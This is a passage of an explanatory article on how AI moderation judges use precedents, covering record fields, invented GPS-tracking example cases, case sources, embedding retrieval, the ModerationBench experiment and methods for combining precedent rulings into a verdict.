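Each precedent in Lu and colleagues' records has a similarity threshold, and the system ignores the precedent unless the new post is at least that similar to it. The researchers set each threshold by checking how many violations it would catch and how many safe posts it would wrongly flag. They gave cases with subtle cues higher thresholds, so that only close matches count. A court's *ratio* also limits where a precedent applies, but by naming the facts that matter. A threshold is based on overall resemblance, and two requests can be almost identical in wording but differ in the one fact that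 decides them.

### A full record and its contrast

Suppose the owners of the monitoring policy finally rule on the GPS watch. Like the earlier precedents, this one is invented.

**Precedent D**

- **Case text:** A daughter asks how to fit a GPS watch on her father, who walks alone every evening. She has not told him that the watch reports where he is. He has dementia and could not follow an explanation. The assistant explains how to fit it.
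- **Ruling:** Compliant.
- **Clause:** "The assistant must not help a user secretly monitor another adult."
- **Reason:** Monitoring is secret when the user keeps it from a person who could otherwise know about it and object. This father could not, and the watch is in plain sight.
- **Facts that would have changed the ruling:** The father could follow an explanation, or the daughter hid the tracker in his clothes.

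**Precedent E**

- **Case text:** A daughter asks how to fit a GPS watch on her father, who walks alone every evening. She has not told him that the watch reports where he is. His mind is sound and he could follow an explanation. The assistant explains how to fit it.
- **Ruling:** Violating.
- **Clause:** The same.
- **Reason:** The father could know about the monitoring and object to it, and his daughter's silence takes that choice from him.
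- **Facts that would have changed the ruling:** The daughter told him what the watch does, and he agreed to wear it.

Without its last two fields, Precedent D could be explained in several ways. A judge might conclude that children may monitor elderly parents, that worry about a person's safety excuses silence, or that a tracker in plain sight is never secret. Precedent E shows that none of these is enough to explain the ruling, because it also involves a parent, a worry about safety and a visible watch, but has the opposite ruling. If a son then asks how to put such a watch on his healthy mother without telling her, a judge with only Precedent D might well allow the reply, while a judge who also has Precedent E has a case that matches the son's in every way that matters.

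In Horty's reason model, the daughter's silence outweighs her worry and the visible watch together in Precedent E. In Precedent D, those two factors plus the father's incapacity outweigh the silence. A judge can therefore infer that the incapacity changed the ruling, even if nobody recorded a reason. A judge can't draw this inference from Precedents A and B. The spouse with the hidden tracker and the ten-year-old with the shared phone location differ in age, relationship to the user and kind of device, and any of these differences could explain the rulings.

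The pair still doesn't show whether incapacity would be enough without the visible watch, since the watch is in plain sight in both cases. It also doesn't show why incapacity matters. Suppose a woman wants to turn on tracking on her husband's phone while he lies unconscious after an accident, and to leave it on. He can't follow an explanation either, so the pair alone favors a ruling of compliant. The recorded reason favors the opposite ruling, because he will wake up and could then know about the tracking and object.

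### Examples written by the policy's authors

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a judge that reads whatever policy the developer supplies. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional safety classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from thousands of labeled examples. When the policy is in the prompt, a handful of examples can be used just to show the boundary between what it allows and what it prohibits.

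OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, written with the open-source safety group ROOST, divides a policy prompt into instructions, definitions, criteria and examples. The examples come last, right before the content to classify. The guide's template has four to six short ones, each labeled 0 or 1, and the guide recommends examples close to the decision boundary on both sides. It compares a good prompt to a policy document combined with training examples. The prompt as a whole should separate similar kinds of content, catch coded or indirect violations and prevent false alarms on edge cases.

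The limit on the number of examples probably has to do with length. OpenAI reports that early testing suggests policies work best at 400 to 600 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), although the model gives reasonable output at around 10,000. For a long policy with several categories, OpenAI advises compressing each category to 300 to 600 tokens, including one or two examples of violations and one or two of non-violations. The guide has no figures comparing four examples with two or twenty, and no explanation for putting the examples last.

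OpenAI's own teen safety policies, released in March 2026, look rather different. They cover six areas, including graphic violence, harmful body ideals and dangerous challenges. The guide reprints the policy on dangerous activities, which is clearly longer than 600 tokens. That policy has 20 lettered entries of examples under its four categories and six more examples near the end.

Most of those examples have no written reason, but each lettered entry has a code that identifies the clause and a label of a few words, such as "Social pressure" or "Material sourcing", that serves as a very short reason. The six examples at the end have only a category code, and two of them form a contrasting pair. "Where can I buy Benadryl?" is allowed, but the same question with "to try the challenge" added, meaning an online dare to overdose on this allergy medicine, is a violation. The two differ only in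 stated intention, and the reason for the different rulings is in the policy's opening paragraph, which bars linking to materials "when user intent is present". Another of the six offers "safety-first steps" for piercing an ear at home and counts as a violation, which should stop a judge from treating every mention of safety as a sign of allowed content.

Each example in a spam policy from the same guide has two labels, one for whether the text is spam and one for whether the user is asking for spam. An AI judge that reads conversations needs this distinction because a harmful request can get a harmless reply. In the monitoring precedents, the ruling is always about the reply.

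Authors have the authority to make these rulings and know what they meant by the policy, but like Hart's drafters, they can only write examples of cases they thought of. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) credits two outside organisations, Common Sense Media and everyone.ai, with helping to refine the edge cases, and offers the policies as a starting point for developers to adapt.

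### Cases built deliberately

A policy's owners can also search systematically for cases they did not think of. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose a way to do this, to build a collection of cases that complements written principles. They tried it on requests for legal advice.

1. **Collect seed cases.** The team gathered 33 questions that someone might ask an AI system. Many came from a Reddit forum on legal advice and others from case studies and case law. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asks what its legal strategy should include.
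2. **Ask experts what matters.** In August 2023 the team ran six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly practicing lawyers in the US and UK. The experts saw the seed cases with five kinds of response: a content warning, a refusal, a general answer, a specific answer with facts, and a follow-up question. They discussed which kinds were appropriate and which features of the case, or "dimensions", affected their view. For the game company these included where it operates, whether minors play, and whether its advertisers also collect data.
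3. **Generate variations.** The team gave GPT-4 a seed case, one dimension and the number of variants to write. For the advertisers' data practices it wrote three. In one the advertisers collect nothing, in another they collect data separately, and in the last they collect it and share it with the company. The prompt also included remarks from the workshops, according to the project's website at the University of Washington, so that the model could infer what values a dimension might take.
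4. **Ask the public to judge and repair.** Crowd workers rate each of the five responses to a case from 1 to 5 on how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same thing. Other workers fix variants that make no sense, by changing the dimension or editing the text, and the new versions go back for rating.

Step 2 produces the dimensions, a field that most records lack. A dimension is a fact that would change an expert's ruling, and step 3 varies it to create contrasting cases. For the monitoring clause, one might ask dementia nurses, privacy lawyers and people who work with victims of stalking which facts would change their rulings. They would probably name the father's mental capacity, whether the watch is visible and whether the daughter has legal authority. A model could then vary each in turn.

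In the published variants, however, GPT-4 also rephrased the rest of the story, so an owner who "runs a popular" company in the seed case becomes "the proprietor of a prominent" one. A judge comparing the variants sees several differences, only one of which should matter. Code that changes a single sentence and copies the rest would avoid this.

The public ratings also contain less information than a ruling, since they show which kind of response people find appropriate but not why. Someone would have to translate them into verdicts under a clause. Feng and colleagues note that some cases make poor precedents because people hold no firm view about them or because key details are missing. They had not settled how many judgments are enough. They involve the public for the sake of legitimacy. If a community's policy rests on rulings about cases, its members have to accept even the rulings they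 would have voted against. When the team described the process, the public judgments were still at the pilot stage, and the team had not yet tested whether the cases work as precedents.

### Decisions from live moderation

Platforms already have millions of decisions on real content. These show what users post, which neither policy authors nor GPT-4 can fully predict, but the records tend to be sparse.

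The social network Bluesky, for example, publishes its moderation labels. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) summarises them, including the standard description and default action for each. The description is the same for every post with that label, so it works as a policy clause rather than a reason for one ruling. Some labels don't reflect a person's judgment, because Bluesky moderates some categories automatically using scores from the company Hive's image classifier, according to *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026). Bluesky also runs country-specific services to meet legal demands. The Turkish service had issued 31 labels, all of which hid a post or an account. An AI judge that learned from these would learn about a government's requirements rather than the platform's policy.

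A delay between a post and its ruling can also leave context out of the precedent. In *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), more than 80% of the labeled posts received their label at least a day after publication. By then the moderators may have seen replies or user reports that the stored text doesn't include.

Public labels also mainly mark violations. A post with no label may have passed review or may never have been reviewed, and nobody can tell which from the public record. The record therefore contains few trustworthy compliant rulings to compare with the violating ones.

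An internal log can contain both kinds of ruling, and Lu and colleagues describe how to filter one. Twenty senior moderators first label a starting library by hand. Decisions from live operation then go into a separate store, and moderators check a sample of each batch. The batch becomes eligible for the library if they agree with at least 95% of the sampled labels.

A batch can meet that bar even if reviewers disagree with many of its borderline rulings. Suppose one case in ten is borderline, and the reviewers agree with every plain ruling but only half the borderline ones, the rate a coin toss would give. Overall agreement is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95%, so the batch passes. Sampling the borderline cases separately would reveal the disagreement.

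### Published decisions with reasons

Meta's Oversight Board comes closest to a court. Its outside members review Meta's decisions about particular posts on Facebook and Instagram, and Meta funds it through a trust. Under the charter of the Oversight Board (2023), a user who has exhausted Meta's appeals can ask for a review, and the Board picks the cases with the greatest potential to guide future decisions. A panel decides by majority if it can't reach consensus. It must explain its decision in plain language and may include the reasons of members who disagreed. The decision goes into a public database.

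The charter gives these decisions three degrees of force:

- **For the post under review,** the decision binds Meta unless carrying it out would break the law.
- **For identical content in a parallel context,** Meta only undertakes to examine whether applying the decision is technically and operationally feasible.
- **For the Board's own later cases,** earlier decisions have "precedential value" and are "highly persuasive" when the facts, policies or other factors are substantially similar.

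The Board's own precedents are therefore advisory, though strongly so, and the charter does not define "substantially similar". *The Meta Oversight Board and the Empty Promise of Legitimacy*, a law review article, disputes even the word "binding", arguing that the Board has no formal legal authority and that its decisions "technically bind no one". They bind Meta only because Meta set the Board up and agreed to comply. This objection matters less for an AI judge, whose precedents all have force only because a developer built the system that way.

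The Oversight Board's full decisions would make unusually good records, because they include the reasoning, and any published disagreement marks a case as borderline. The short entries on its website are much less useful. One entry in *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* concerns a Facebook post that criticised Senegal's debts under its former president, Macky Sall, and said he deserved "the public guillotine". Meta removed the post, and the Board overturned that decision. The entry alone doesn't show whether the Board did so because of the figure of speech, the political subject or the fact that Sall was out of office. A judge that read it without the reasons might conclude that calls for a politician's death are generally fine.

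The Board is also slow and selective. It could supply a library with a few well-argued rulings on hard clauses, but nowhere near the 40,000 cases in Lu and colleagues' largest library. Its cases concern people's posts, so a developer judging an assistant's replies would have to decide how much of the rulings applies.

### Testing whether reasons help

There are good arguments for recording reasons, but no published experiment appears to have compared an AI judge's verdicts under a written policy when given the same precedents with and without their reasons. Chen and colleagues had most of what they needed for such an experiment, since their library included explanations written by Llama 3 70B. They tested the effect of the library's size, the number of examples and the choice of embedding model, but not the effect of removing the explanations.

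Lu and colleagues' system doesn't use reasons when it decides. It compares the new post with stored ones and counts the labels of those that are similar enough, while the rationales stay on file for audits. On their benchmark of posts about hostility between the sexes, it averaged 84.6% precision and 83.9% recall across four risk levels, against 79.5% and 78.6% for their version of Class-RAG. Good results on that task evidently don't require reasons, but the two systems differ in too many ways for the comparison to show what reasons would add.

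One study varied the reasons. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used language models to judge whether passages extracted from European Court of Human Rights cases were enough to explain the outcomes. The researchers gave some of the models worked examples with a legal expert's explanations, written either as brief comments or in polished form. With examples, nearly all the models reached fair agreement with the expert on this question, whereas one had done very poorly without them. But the study used only 30 documents, the agreement scores were unreliable judging by their confidence intervals, and both kinds of example included reasons.

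If a library has rulings but no reasons, a developer may want a model to write the reasons. *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that models write much better reasons when they are first given the correct label. Adding sample reasons for the model to imitate made its reasons more comprehensive but also longer and more rigid, with no overall gain. However, a model that is given a ruling will explain a wrong one as readily as a right one, so somebody with authority over the policy still has to check that the reason matches their own.

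The best controlled evidence on the fields of a precedent separates the effect of the case text from that of the ruling, using precedents without reasons. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models approve or deny refund requests and similar claims under written policies. They paraphrased nine real policies, such as the refund rules of the games shop Steam, and chose 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash sometimes approved and sometimes denied. For each request they wrote six near-copies with a few details changed, three that deserved approval under the rules and three that deserved denial. The model then decided the original request next to three near-copies that all deserved the same ruling. These were all labeled "approve", all labeled "deny" or shown without rulings.

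| Ruling shown on all three precedents | Approval rate, precedents that deserved approval | Approval rate, precedents that deserved denial |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Deny | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Changing the rulings from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by about 42 points on average, so a wrong entry in that field can do a lot of damage. The facts had the opposite effect. When no rulings were shown, approval was 26 points lower with precedents that deserved approval than with precedents that deserved denial. One explanation Yao and colleagues suggest is that the model compares the request with its precedents, so a request that misses a limit looks weaker next to three that meet it.

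Yao and colleagues had three people judge a sample of the requests, and the effect was about as large on requests the people would approve (25 points) as on those they would deny (23 points). If the model were only responding to what the new request lacks, which could be a reasonable way to distinguish it from the precedent, the effect should be concentrated on requests that ought to fail. The model may also be giving weight to differences that the policy doesn't make decisive. With a written reason, it could in principle identify which differences to ignore.

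The main experiment always showed three precedents with the same ruling, so it does not test a contrasting pair like Precedents D and E. But the ruling field has the most influence when the precedents are near-copies of the request. Switching the rulings on those near-copies moved approval by 43 points, compared with only 9 points in the same run when the precedents were near-copies of a different request under the same policy. A contrasting pair gives the judge two near-copies of the request with opposite rulings, and which one it follows may depend on whether it detects the one sentence that differs between them.

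## Choosing which precedents the judge sees

Precedents D and E help the judge only if they are in its prompt. A developer with five precedents can include them all, but a platform with 40,000 has to choose which ones to include. Fixed examples are precedents that the developer writes into the prompt once and shows for every case. Retrieved precedents are ones that the system picks from a case library for each new case.

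Fixed examples are easier to control because the policy's owners can read all of them, check each ruling and test the whole prompt before release. They are also cheaper to run, because a model can reuse its processing of opening text that stays the same between cases. But a short list covers few situations, and the GPS watch example would take up space in the prompt even when the user is asking about a colleague's email. With retrieval, the library can hold thousands of rulings while the judge reads only a handful, so the quality of its verdicts depends partly on how well the system finds similar cases.

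### Finding the nearest cases

Most systems measure closeness by comparing embeddings. The usual procedure has four steps.

1. **Embed the library.** An embedding model converts each stored case into a list of numbers, or vector. Training has taught the model to give texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions.
2. **Embed the new case** with the same model.
3. **Score each stored case** by its cosine similarity to the new one.
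4. **Take the nearest *k*** and add them to the prompt with their rulings.

For a new case with vector x and a stored case with vector c, cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(x, c) = (x · c) / (‖x‖ ‖c‖) = Σ xᵢcᵢ / (√Σ xᵢ² × √Σ cᵢ²)

Vectors that point in the same direction score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. There is no standard value for *k*. Lu and colleagues use 16, while *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) uses 5.

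Suppose a husband asks how to fit a GPS tracker to the dashboard of his wife's car. She has dementia, sometimes drives off and gets lost, and could not follow an explanation of the tracker. The assistant explains how. Precedent D, the GPS watch, favours a ruling of compliant, because the wife could not know about the monitoring and object to it, and the tracker is in plain sight.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, none with an obvious meaning. This example uses only three, with invented values, to measure how much a text is about tracking devices, marriage and illness.

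| Case | Devices | Marriage | Illness | Similarity to new case | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New case: tracker in wife's car | 3 | 2 | 2 | | |
| A: hidden tracker on spouse's car | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.87 | Violating |
| C: hidden tracker in sister's bag | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.73 | Violating |
| D: watch for father with dementia | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.69 | Compliant |

The score for Precedent A is (9 + 4 + 0) / (√17 × √13) ≈ 0.87. Precedent A ranks first because both requests involve a marriage and a tracker, although neither matters under the clause. With *k* = 2, the judge sees two precedents that were violations, but not the only precedent whose reason covers the wife's condition.

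Raising *k* to 3 would bring in Precedent D, but in a large library fifty other cases about suspicious spouses may rank ahead of it. Another option is to retrieve the nearest violating case and the nearest compliant case separately, which here gives A and D. Contrasting pairs such as Precedents D and E also help. They share nearly all their wording, so a new case that is close to one will be close to the other, and the judge will probably see both rulings.

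### The ModerationBench experiment

For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and Saarland University compared several ways of choosing examples with giving the judge a detailed policy. They built a benchmark called ModerationBench from 4,000 Bluesky posts, in four groups of 1,000:

- **Random Posts** are a sample of everything people posted between March and December 2025.
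- **Moderated Posts** are posts that Bluesky had labeled, in equal numbers for nine labels such as "porn", "rude" and "threat".
- **Near-moderated Posts** are posts that Bluesky had not labeled but whose embeddings are close to those of the Moderated Posts.
- **Safe Posts** come from the verified accounts of organisations such as news outlets, universities and government bodies.

Two of the researchers ran a 100-post pilot and wrote explicit rules for the unclear cases it turned up. They then separately labeled every post as safe or unsafe under Bluesky's published definitions, and Cohen's kappa between them was 0.81. They settled some disagreements by discussion, and a third researcher decided the rest. They ruled 2.7% of the Random Posts unsafe, 83.7% of the Moderated Posts, 34.6% of the Near-moderated Posts and none of the Safe Posts. None of the three was a professional moderator, and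 they judged each post without its thread or any linked pages. The missing context matters most for a label like "rude".

The judges were vision-language models, which read images as well as text. In one set of tests, the researchers gave them written policy and no examples, using up to three parts of Bluesky's policy:

- **Labels** (242 words) give a one-sentence description of each kind of violation.
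- **Rationale** (1,574 words) consists of Bluesky's community guidelines, which explain the principles behind moderation and list protected kinds of expression.
- **Details** (1,198 words) say what falls within each label and what does not. For example, crude language aimed at an object or a situation is not "rude".

Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators follow, so the researchers based most of the details on the documentation for Hive's image classifier and had a language model turn it into policy points.

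In the other set of tests, the judges received the short label descriptions and about 100 examples, ten for each of the nine labels and ten safe posts. The violating examples were posts that Bluesky's own moderation service had labeled. The researchers tried three ways of choosing them:

- **Random:** any ten posts with the label.
- **Prototypical:** the ten posts closest to the average embedding of all posts with the label, which makes them typical cases.
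- **Contextual:** the ten posts with the label that are closest to the new post.

Random and prototypical examples are the same for every case, while contextual examples are precedents retrieved for each case. None of the example prompts contained the rationale or details, so the experiment compares examples with a full policy and does not show the effect of adding examples to that policy.

### Policy text against typical examples

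The details were the most helpful part of the written policy. They reduced over-flagging and raised F1 on Random Posts for every model, by up to 25%. The rationale helped less consistently. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest F1 on Random Posts, 0.60 with all three parts, and scored almost the same with prototypical examples. Bluesky's deployed system scored 0.22.

| F1 | Random Posts, full policy | Random Posts, prototypical examples | Near-moderated Posts, full policy | Near-moderated Posts, prototypical examples |
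|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

The difference between 0.60 and 0.59 comes from one harmless post. Only about two dozen Random Posts are unsafe, and Gemini's published scores are consistent with 16 correct flags out of 24 in both set-ups, with 13 false alarms under the policy and 14 with the examples. With so few unsafe posts, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

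F1 also doesn't show how Gemma's behaviour changed. With the policy, Gemma caught 67% of the unsafe Random Posts, and 42% of its flags were correct. With prototypical examples, it caught 92%, but only 31% of its flags were correct. A platform that sends every flag to a human reviewer might prefer the examples, while one that removes posts automatically probably would not.

The three judges scored almost the same on the Moderated Posts, between 0.91 and 0.93 with either kind of guidance. But a judge that flagged every post would score 0.91, because most of those posts are violations.

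Gemma was the only open-weight model that used examples effectively. Others, including the Qwen models, did worse with examples than with the full policy. Written details therefore improved results more reliably across models.

### Agreement between judges

The researchers measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected score that is less distorted than kappa when nearly all cases get the same label. On the Moderated Posts, the AC1 between Gemma and Qwen 3.5 was 0.78 with the full policy, and the AC1 between Gemma and Gemini was 0.82 with prototypical examples. Because the pairs of models differ, we can't conclude from these scores that examples make judges agree more. Of the three ways of choosing examples, choosing prototypical ones produced the most agreement.

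Gemma gave 82.4% of the Moderated Posts the same label whether it had the full policy or prototypical examples. It judged 27 posts safe with the policy but unsafe with the examples, and the human labels matched the policy verdict for 22 of them. Many of these were mild insults, profanity or political argument. The other five were violations that Gemma caught only with the examples, including a political post that contained slurs.

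When Gemma and Qwen disagreed under the full policy, they tended to quote different parts of it. On posts that Gemma called rude and Qwen called safe, Gemma more often cited the definition of "rude", and Qwen cited the exceptions to it. Two of the researchers then judged which model's verdict was better in each disagreement, and their agreement with each other was low (kappa 0.27). Many of these posts seem to be truly borderline.

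### Why the nearest examples did worst

Contextual examples led most judges to flag far too many posts, even though each example was the closest available match to the post being judged. Across the ten models tested with examples, the judges wrongly flagged 13.6% of safe Random Posts with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with contextual ones. Gemma 3 flagged 28% of all Random Posts with prototypical examples and 55% with contextual ones. Gemini flagged under 6% with any of the three types of example.

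The "rude" label accounted for much of this. The ten models wrongly called posts rude 523 times with prototypical examples and 1,247 times with contextual ones. Gemma 3's false alarms for sexual content rose from 30 to 176. The researchers suspect that several models were matching superficial features of the wording or images.

This is puzzling because retrieving similar cases helps elsewhere. Mazzoni and Failla, for example, found that the five nearest past cases improved their stronger judge on a text version of the same benchmark. A possible explanation is that ModerationBench's judges received close matches that broke the policy but none that complied with it.

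The paper's appendix partly supports this. The contextual prompts did include the ten safe posts nearest to the new post, but those came from a separate pool of 844,344 posts by 194 organisational accounts, not from ordinary users' posts that a moderator had considered and allowed. Suppose someone writes that their printer is "a useless piece of garbage". The nearest posts labelled "rude" might call a person useless garbage, and the nearest safe post might be a technology magazine's printer review. The judge needs a post that swears at a printer and was ruled compliant. The exception for crude language aimed at objects would also settle the case, but the example prompts left it out.

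The separate pool cannot be the whole explanation, because the random and prototypical prompts also drew their safe examples from organisations. The trouble may come from combining that pool with close matches. Prototypical examples place the printer post next to typical insults, which makes it easier to see that the post targets nobody, while contextual examples place it next to the violations that look most like it. As Yao and colleagues found with refund requests, rulings influence a verdict much more when the precedents are near-copies of the case.

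Contextual retrieval may also select the examples with the least reliable labels. The researchers judged about one in six Moderated Posts safe, even though Bluesky had labeled them as violations. If the examples are mislabeled at a similar rate, a harmless post will probably resemble the mislabeled ones more than it resembles real violations. Choosing the posts nearest to a label's average would tend to leave the mislabeled ones out.

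The way the researchers combined verdicts probably made all three strategies flag more posts. The full set of examples was too long for open-weight models, so those models judged each post in three separate calls, for sexual content, graphic content and hostile language. A post counted as unsafe if any call found a violation. If each call wrongly flags 5% of harmless posts and the mistakes are independent, the combined judge wrongly flags 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14% of them. At 10% per call, it wrongly flags 27%. Every strategy used this rule, so it helps explain why so many judges over-flagged but not why contextual examples were worse.

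The researchers did not test whether close compliant cases would have fixed the problem. One test would be to keep the contextual prompts but draw the safe examples from ordinary users' posts that human reviewers had ruled acceptable. If the explanation is right, false alarms should fall, especially for "rude".

The difference from Mazzoni and Failla's result fits the hypothesis. They retrieved examples from the benchmark's own posts, which carried the researchers' safe or unsafe labels, so a close match could have either ruling. About two-thirds of the Near-moderated Posts are safe despite resembling violations, the kind of case the ModerationBench prompts lacked. But Mazzoni and Failla also used other models, replaced images with written descriptions and showed 5 examples instead of about 100, and any of these changes might explain the difference.

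None of the three strategies follows OpenAI's advice to show examples near the boundary on both sides. Prototypical examples are chosen to be far from the boundary, and contextual examples are close to the new post, which may itself be far from any boundary. Prototypical examples probably worked well on Random Posts because most of those posts are clear-cut.

### The cost of long example prompts

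Examples lengthen every prompt, and images lengthen it a great deal. The researchers reported what it cost to label all of ModerationBench with the two commercial models:

| Judge | Full policy | Random examples | Prototypical examples | Contextual examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $41 | $158 | $113 | $494 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | $63 | $819 | $2,001 | $2,553 |

Gemini cost about one cent per post with the full policy and twelve cents with contextual examples. GPT-5.6 Terra cost about 50 cents per post with prototypical examples, and its F1 on Random Posts improved by only 0.01.

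Examples also slowed the judges down. Gemma took just under a second per post with the full policy, about six seconds with prototypical examples and almost fifteen with contextual ones. Contextual examples are slowest partly because they change with every post, so the model cannot reuse its processing of them. The three separate calls also add to the delay.

Examples can also trigger a provider's own safety filter. Google's API blocked Gemini on 11.4% of the Moderated Posts when the prompts included examples, compared with at most 0.7% when they contained only policy text. The blocked posts were mostly sexual, and the researchers suspect that explicit examples contributed. A judge meant to catch harmful content would then return no verdict on the posts where one is most important.

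These figures come from an extreme design, with about 100 examples per post, many of them images. A judge that reads four short text precedents would cost far less. Developers can also run the judge several times without precedents and retrieve them only if its verdicts split. Yao and colleagues provide some support for this with a test in which they showed the judge precedents from a related request and switched the recorded rulings from "deny" to "approve". Approval rose by 13 points on requests that the judge had sometimes approved and sometimes denied, but did not change on requests that it had always denied. On requests that it had always approved, the estimated effect was 10 points, but this was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. However, the test measured how far rulings move the verdict, not whether they make it more accurate. If a judge consistently gives the wrong verdict,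 this method would never retrieve the precedent that could correct it.

### Retrieving by the facts that matter

The husband's request resembled Precedent A because both involved a marriage and a tracker. A better search would ignore those details and compare the facts that affect the ruling. One way to do this is to change what the system embeds. Lu and colleagues embed their digest of each post because they think broad resemblance misses subtle distinctions near the boundaries of a policy. For pictures, the original may work better than a summary. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025), which describes an image filter, reports better results from comparing images than from comparing their captions, probably because captions leave out detail.

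Legal search has a related problem because two cases can raise the same legal question on quite different facts. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) describes a system in which a language model writes the three legal questions most relevant to the facts. The system uses those questions to search for judgments, and the model picks out the ones that address more than one question. It gives each a relevance score from 1 to 10 and a reason.

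For the monitoring clause, the questions might be whether the monitored person could understand and object to the monitoring, and whether the user hid the device.

| Case | Could the person understand and object? | Did the user hide the device? |
|---|---|---|
| New case: tracker in wife's car | No | No |
| A: hidden tracker on spouse's car | Presumably | Yes |
| C: hidden tracker in sister's bag | Yes | Yes |
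| D: watch for father with dementia | No | No |

Precedent D now matches on both questions, while Precedents A and C match on neither. This resembles comparing cases by their factors, as HYPO did, so a person or model still has to supply the right questions. Before the policy's owners ruled on the GPS watch, a list of questions about the monitoring clause might have covered consent and concealment but not capacity. The field for facts that would have changed the ruling is a natural source of questions.

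A developer can also train the embedding model to place each new case close to the relevant precedents. *CaseFacts* (2026) pairs legal claims with the US Supreme Court cases that bear on them. Training embedding models on these pairs consistently improved the chance that the right case came first in the search results. For an AI judge, the training pairs could come from reviewers who record which precedent they relied on for each ruling. A platform with a few dozen precedents would not have enough pairs, and the model might need retraining whenever a policy change altered which precedents were relevant.

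Another approach is to search in two stages. A quick similarity search returns perhaps twenty candidates, and a language model reads them and keeps the ones that apply. *TriBench-Ko* (2026), a benchmark for language models in judicial work, tests this second stage by giving a model retrieved cases and asking which are pertinent, so the model has to tell leading authorities from cases that only look similar. In the husband's case, the model could reject Precedent A despite its high score, provided that Precedent D is among the twenty. The extra reading takes time, and the model might keep the precedents that favour a verdict it already leans towards. Showing the judge at least one surviving case on each side, where there is one, would reduce that risk.

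No search can return a precedent that the library doesn't contain. *CARO* (2026) criticises retrieval from a fixed database for this reason and proposes training a moderation model to write its own analogies for each new case. That might improve the model's reasoning, but nobody responsible for the policy would have approved the rulings in those analogies.

Even a well-chosen precedent can mislead if it records only the facts and the result. *GLARE* (2025), which describes a system for predicting court judgments, reports that such precedents lead models to match facts superficially. The system therefore stores with each case an explanation of why the correct charge applies and similar charges do not. Reasons also seem to help the image filter, where removing them from the precedents reduced performance by about 2%, roughly as much as removing the policy definition. Few other experiments have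 tested recorded reasons, and this effect is small and concerns images.

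## Turning precedents into a verdict

For the husband who wants a GPS tracker on his wife's dashboard, a search might return Precedents A, C and D. Two were ruled violating and one compliant, and the system has to turn these rulings into a single verdict. Developers have three main ways to do this.

- **Free reading:** The judge reads all the precedents in one prompt and decides for itself. The precedents are advisory, because nothing stops the judge from departing from them.
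- **Adopt or distinguish:** The judge takes the precedents one at a time and rules on whether each applies to the new case. Code then works out the verdict from the rulings of those that apply, which makes the precedents binding.
- **Voting:** Code counts the rulings on the nearest precedents and returns the most common one. No language model compares the cases.

Most of the judges described so far, including those in the ModerationBench experiment, use free reading. With fifteen precedents, free reading takes one model call with a long prompt, adopt-or-distinguish takes fifteen calls with short prompts, and voting takes none.

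The methods differ most when precedents conflict. A vote on the husband's request comes out two to one for violating. Counting favors common situations, so fifty cases about jealous spouses will outvote the library's one case about dementia. Courts work differently, since ten trial decisions cannot outweigh one from the highest court. A voting system can at least exclude poor matches, as Lu and colleagues do with similarity thresholds, and send a case to a person when no precedent qualifies.

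Free reading has no fixed procedure for resolving conflicts between precedents. The judge might apply Precedent D because the wife could not follow an explanation, or it might apply the two rulings that mention hidden trackers. The developer can prompt it to prefer the newest ruling or the one with the closest facts, but can't easily check whether it did. Adopt-or-distinguish leaves a record of which precedents the judge applied. Its best-known test also includes a version of each of the other two methods.

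### Case law grounding

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2025) introduces a three-step procedure that a person or a language model can carry out.

1. **Retrieve.** An embedding model finds the 15 past cases closest to the new one.
2. **Select.** The judge marks each retrieved case as a precedent or as one that doesn't apply. A case is a precedent if its circumstances are similar enough to support the same decision. It doesn't apply if a critical difference means that the argument for the old decision would not carry over.
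3. **Derive the verdict.** Code takes the most common ruling among the selected precedents. If two rulings tie, the one with the case nearest to the new case wins.

A precedent that doesn't apply can still have the same outcome as the new case. For example, a ruling about an adult may be no guide to a case about a child, even if both end in a violation. Selecting a case is like a court adopting a precedent, and rejecting one is like a court distinguishing it, except that the AI judge doesn't have to give a reason for either.

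If the judge rejects every retrieved case, the code treats them as tied at zero votes, and the nearest one determines the verdict. Here are the possible results for the husband's request, using the similarity scores from the earlier example, in which Precedent A is nearest.

| Precedents the judge selects | Count | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| D | 1 compliant | Compliant |
| A and D | 1 to 1, and A is nearer | Violating |
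| A, C and D | 2 to 1 for violating | Violating |
| None | 0 to 0, and A is nearest | Violating |

The last row is hard to defend. A court that has distinguished every precedent is free to decide the case on its merits, but here Precedent A determines the verdict even though the judge has ruled that it doesn't apply. For the same reason, if all 15 retrieved cases have the same ruling, the verdict will match that ruling whatever the judge thinks of them. Referring such cases to a person, or letting the judge go back to the policy text, would be closer to what courts do.

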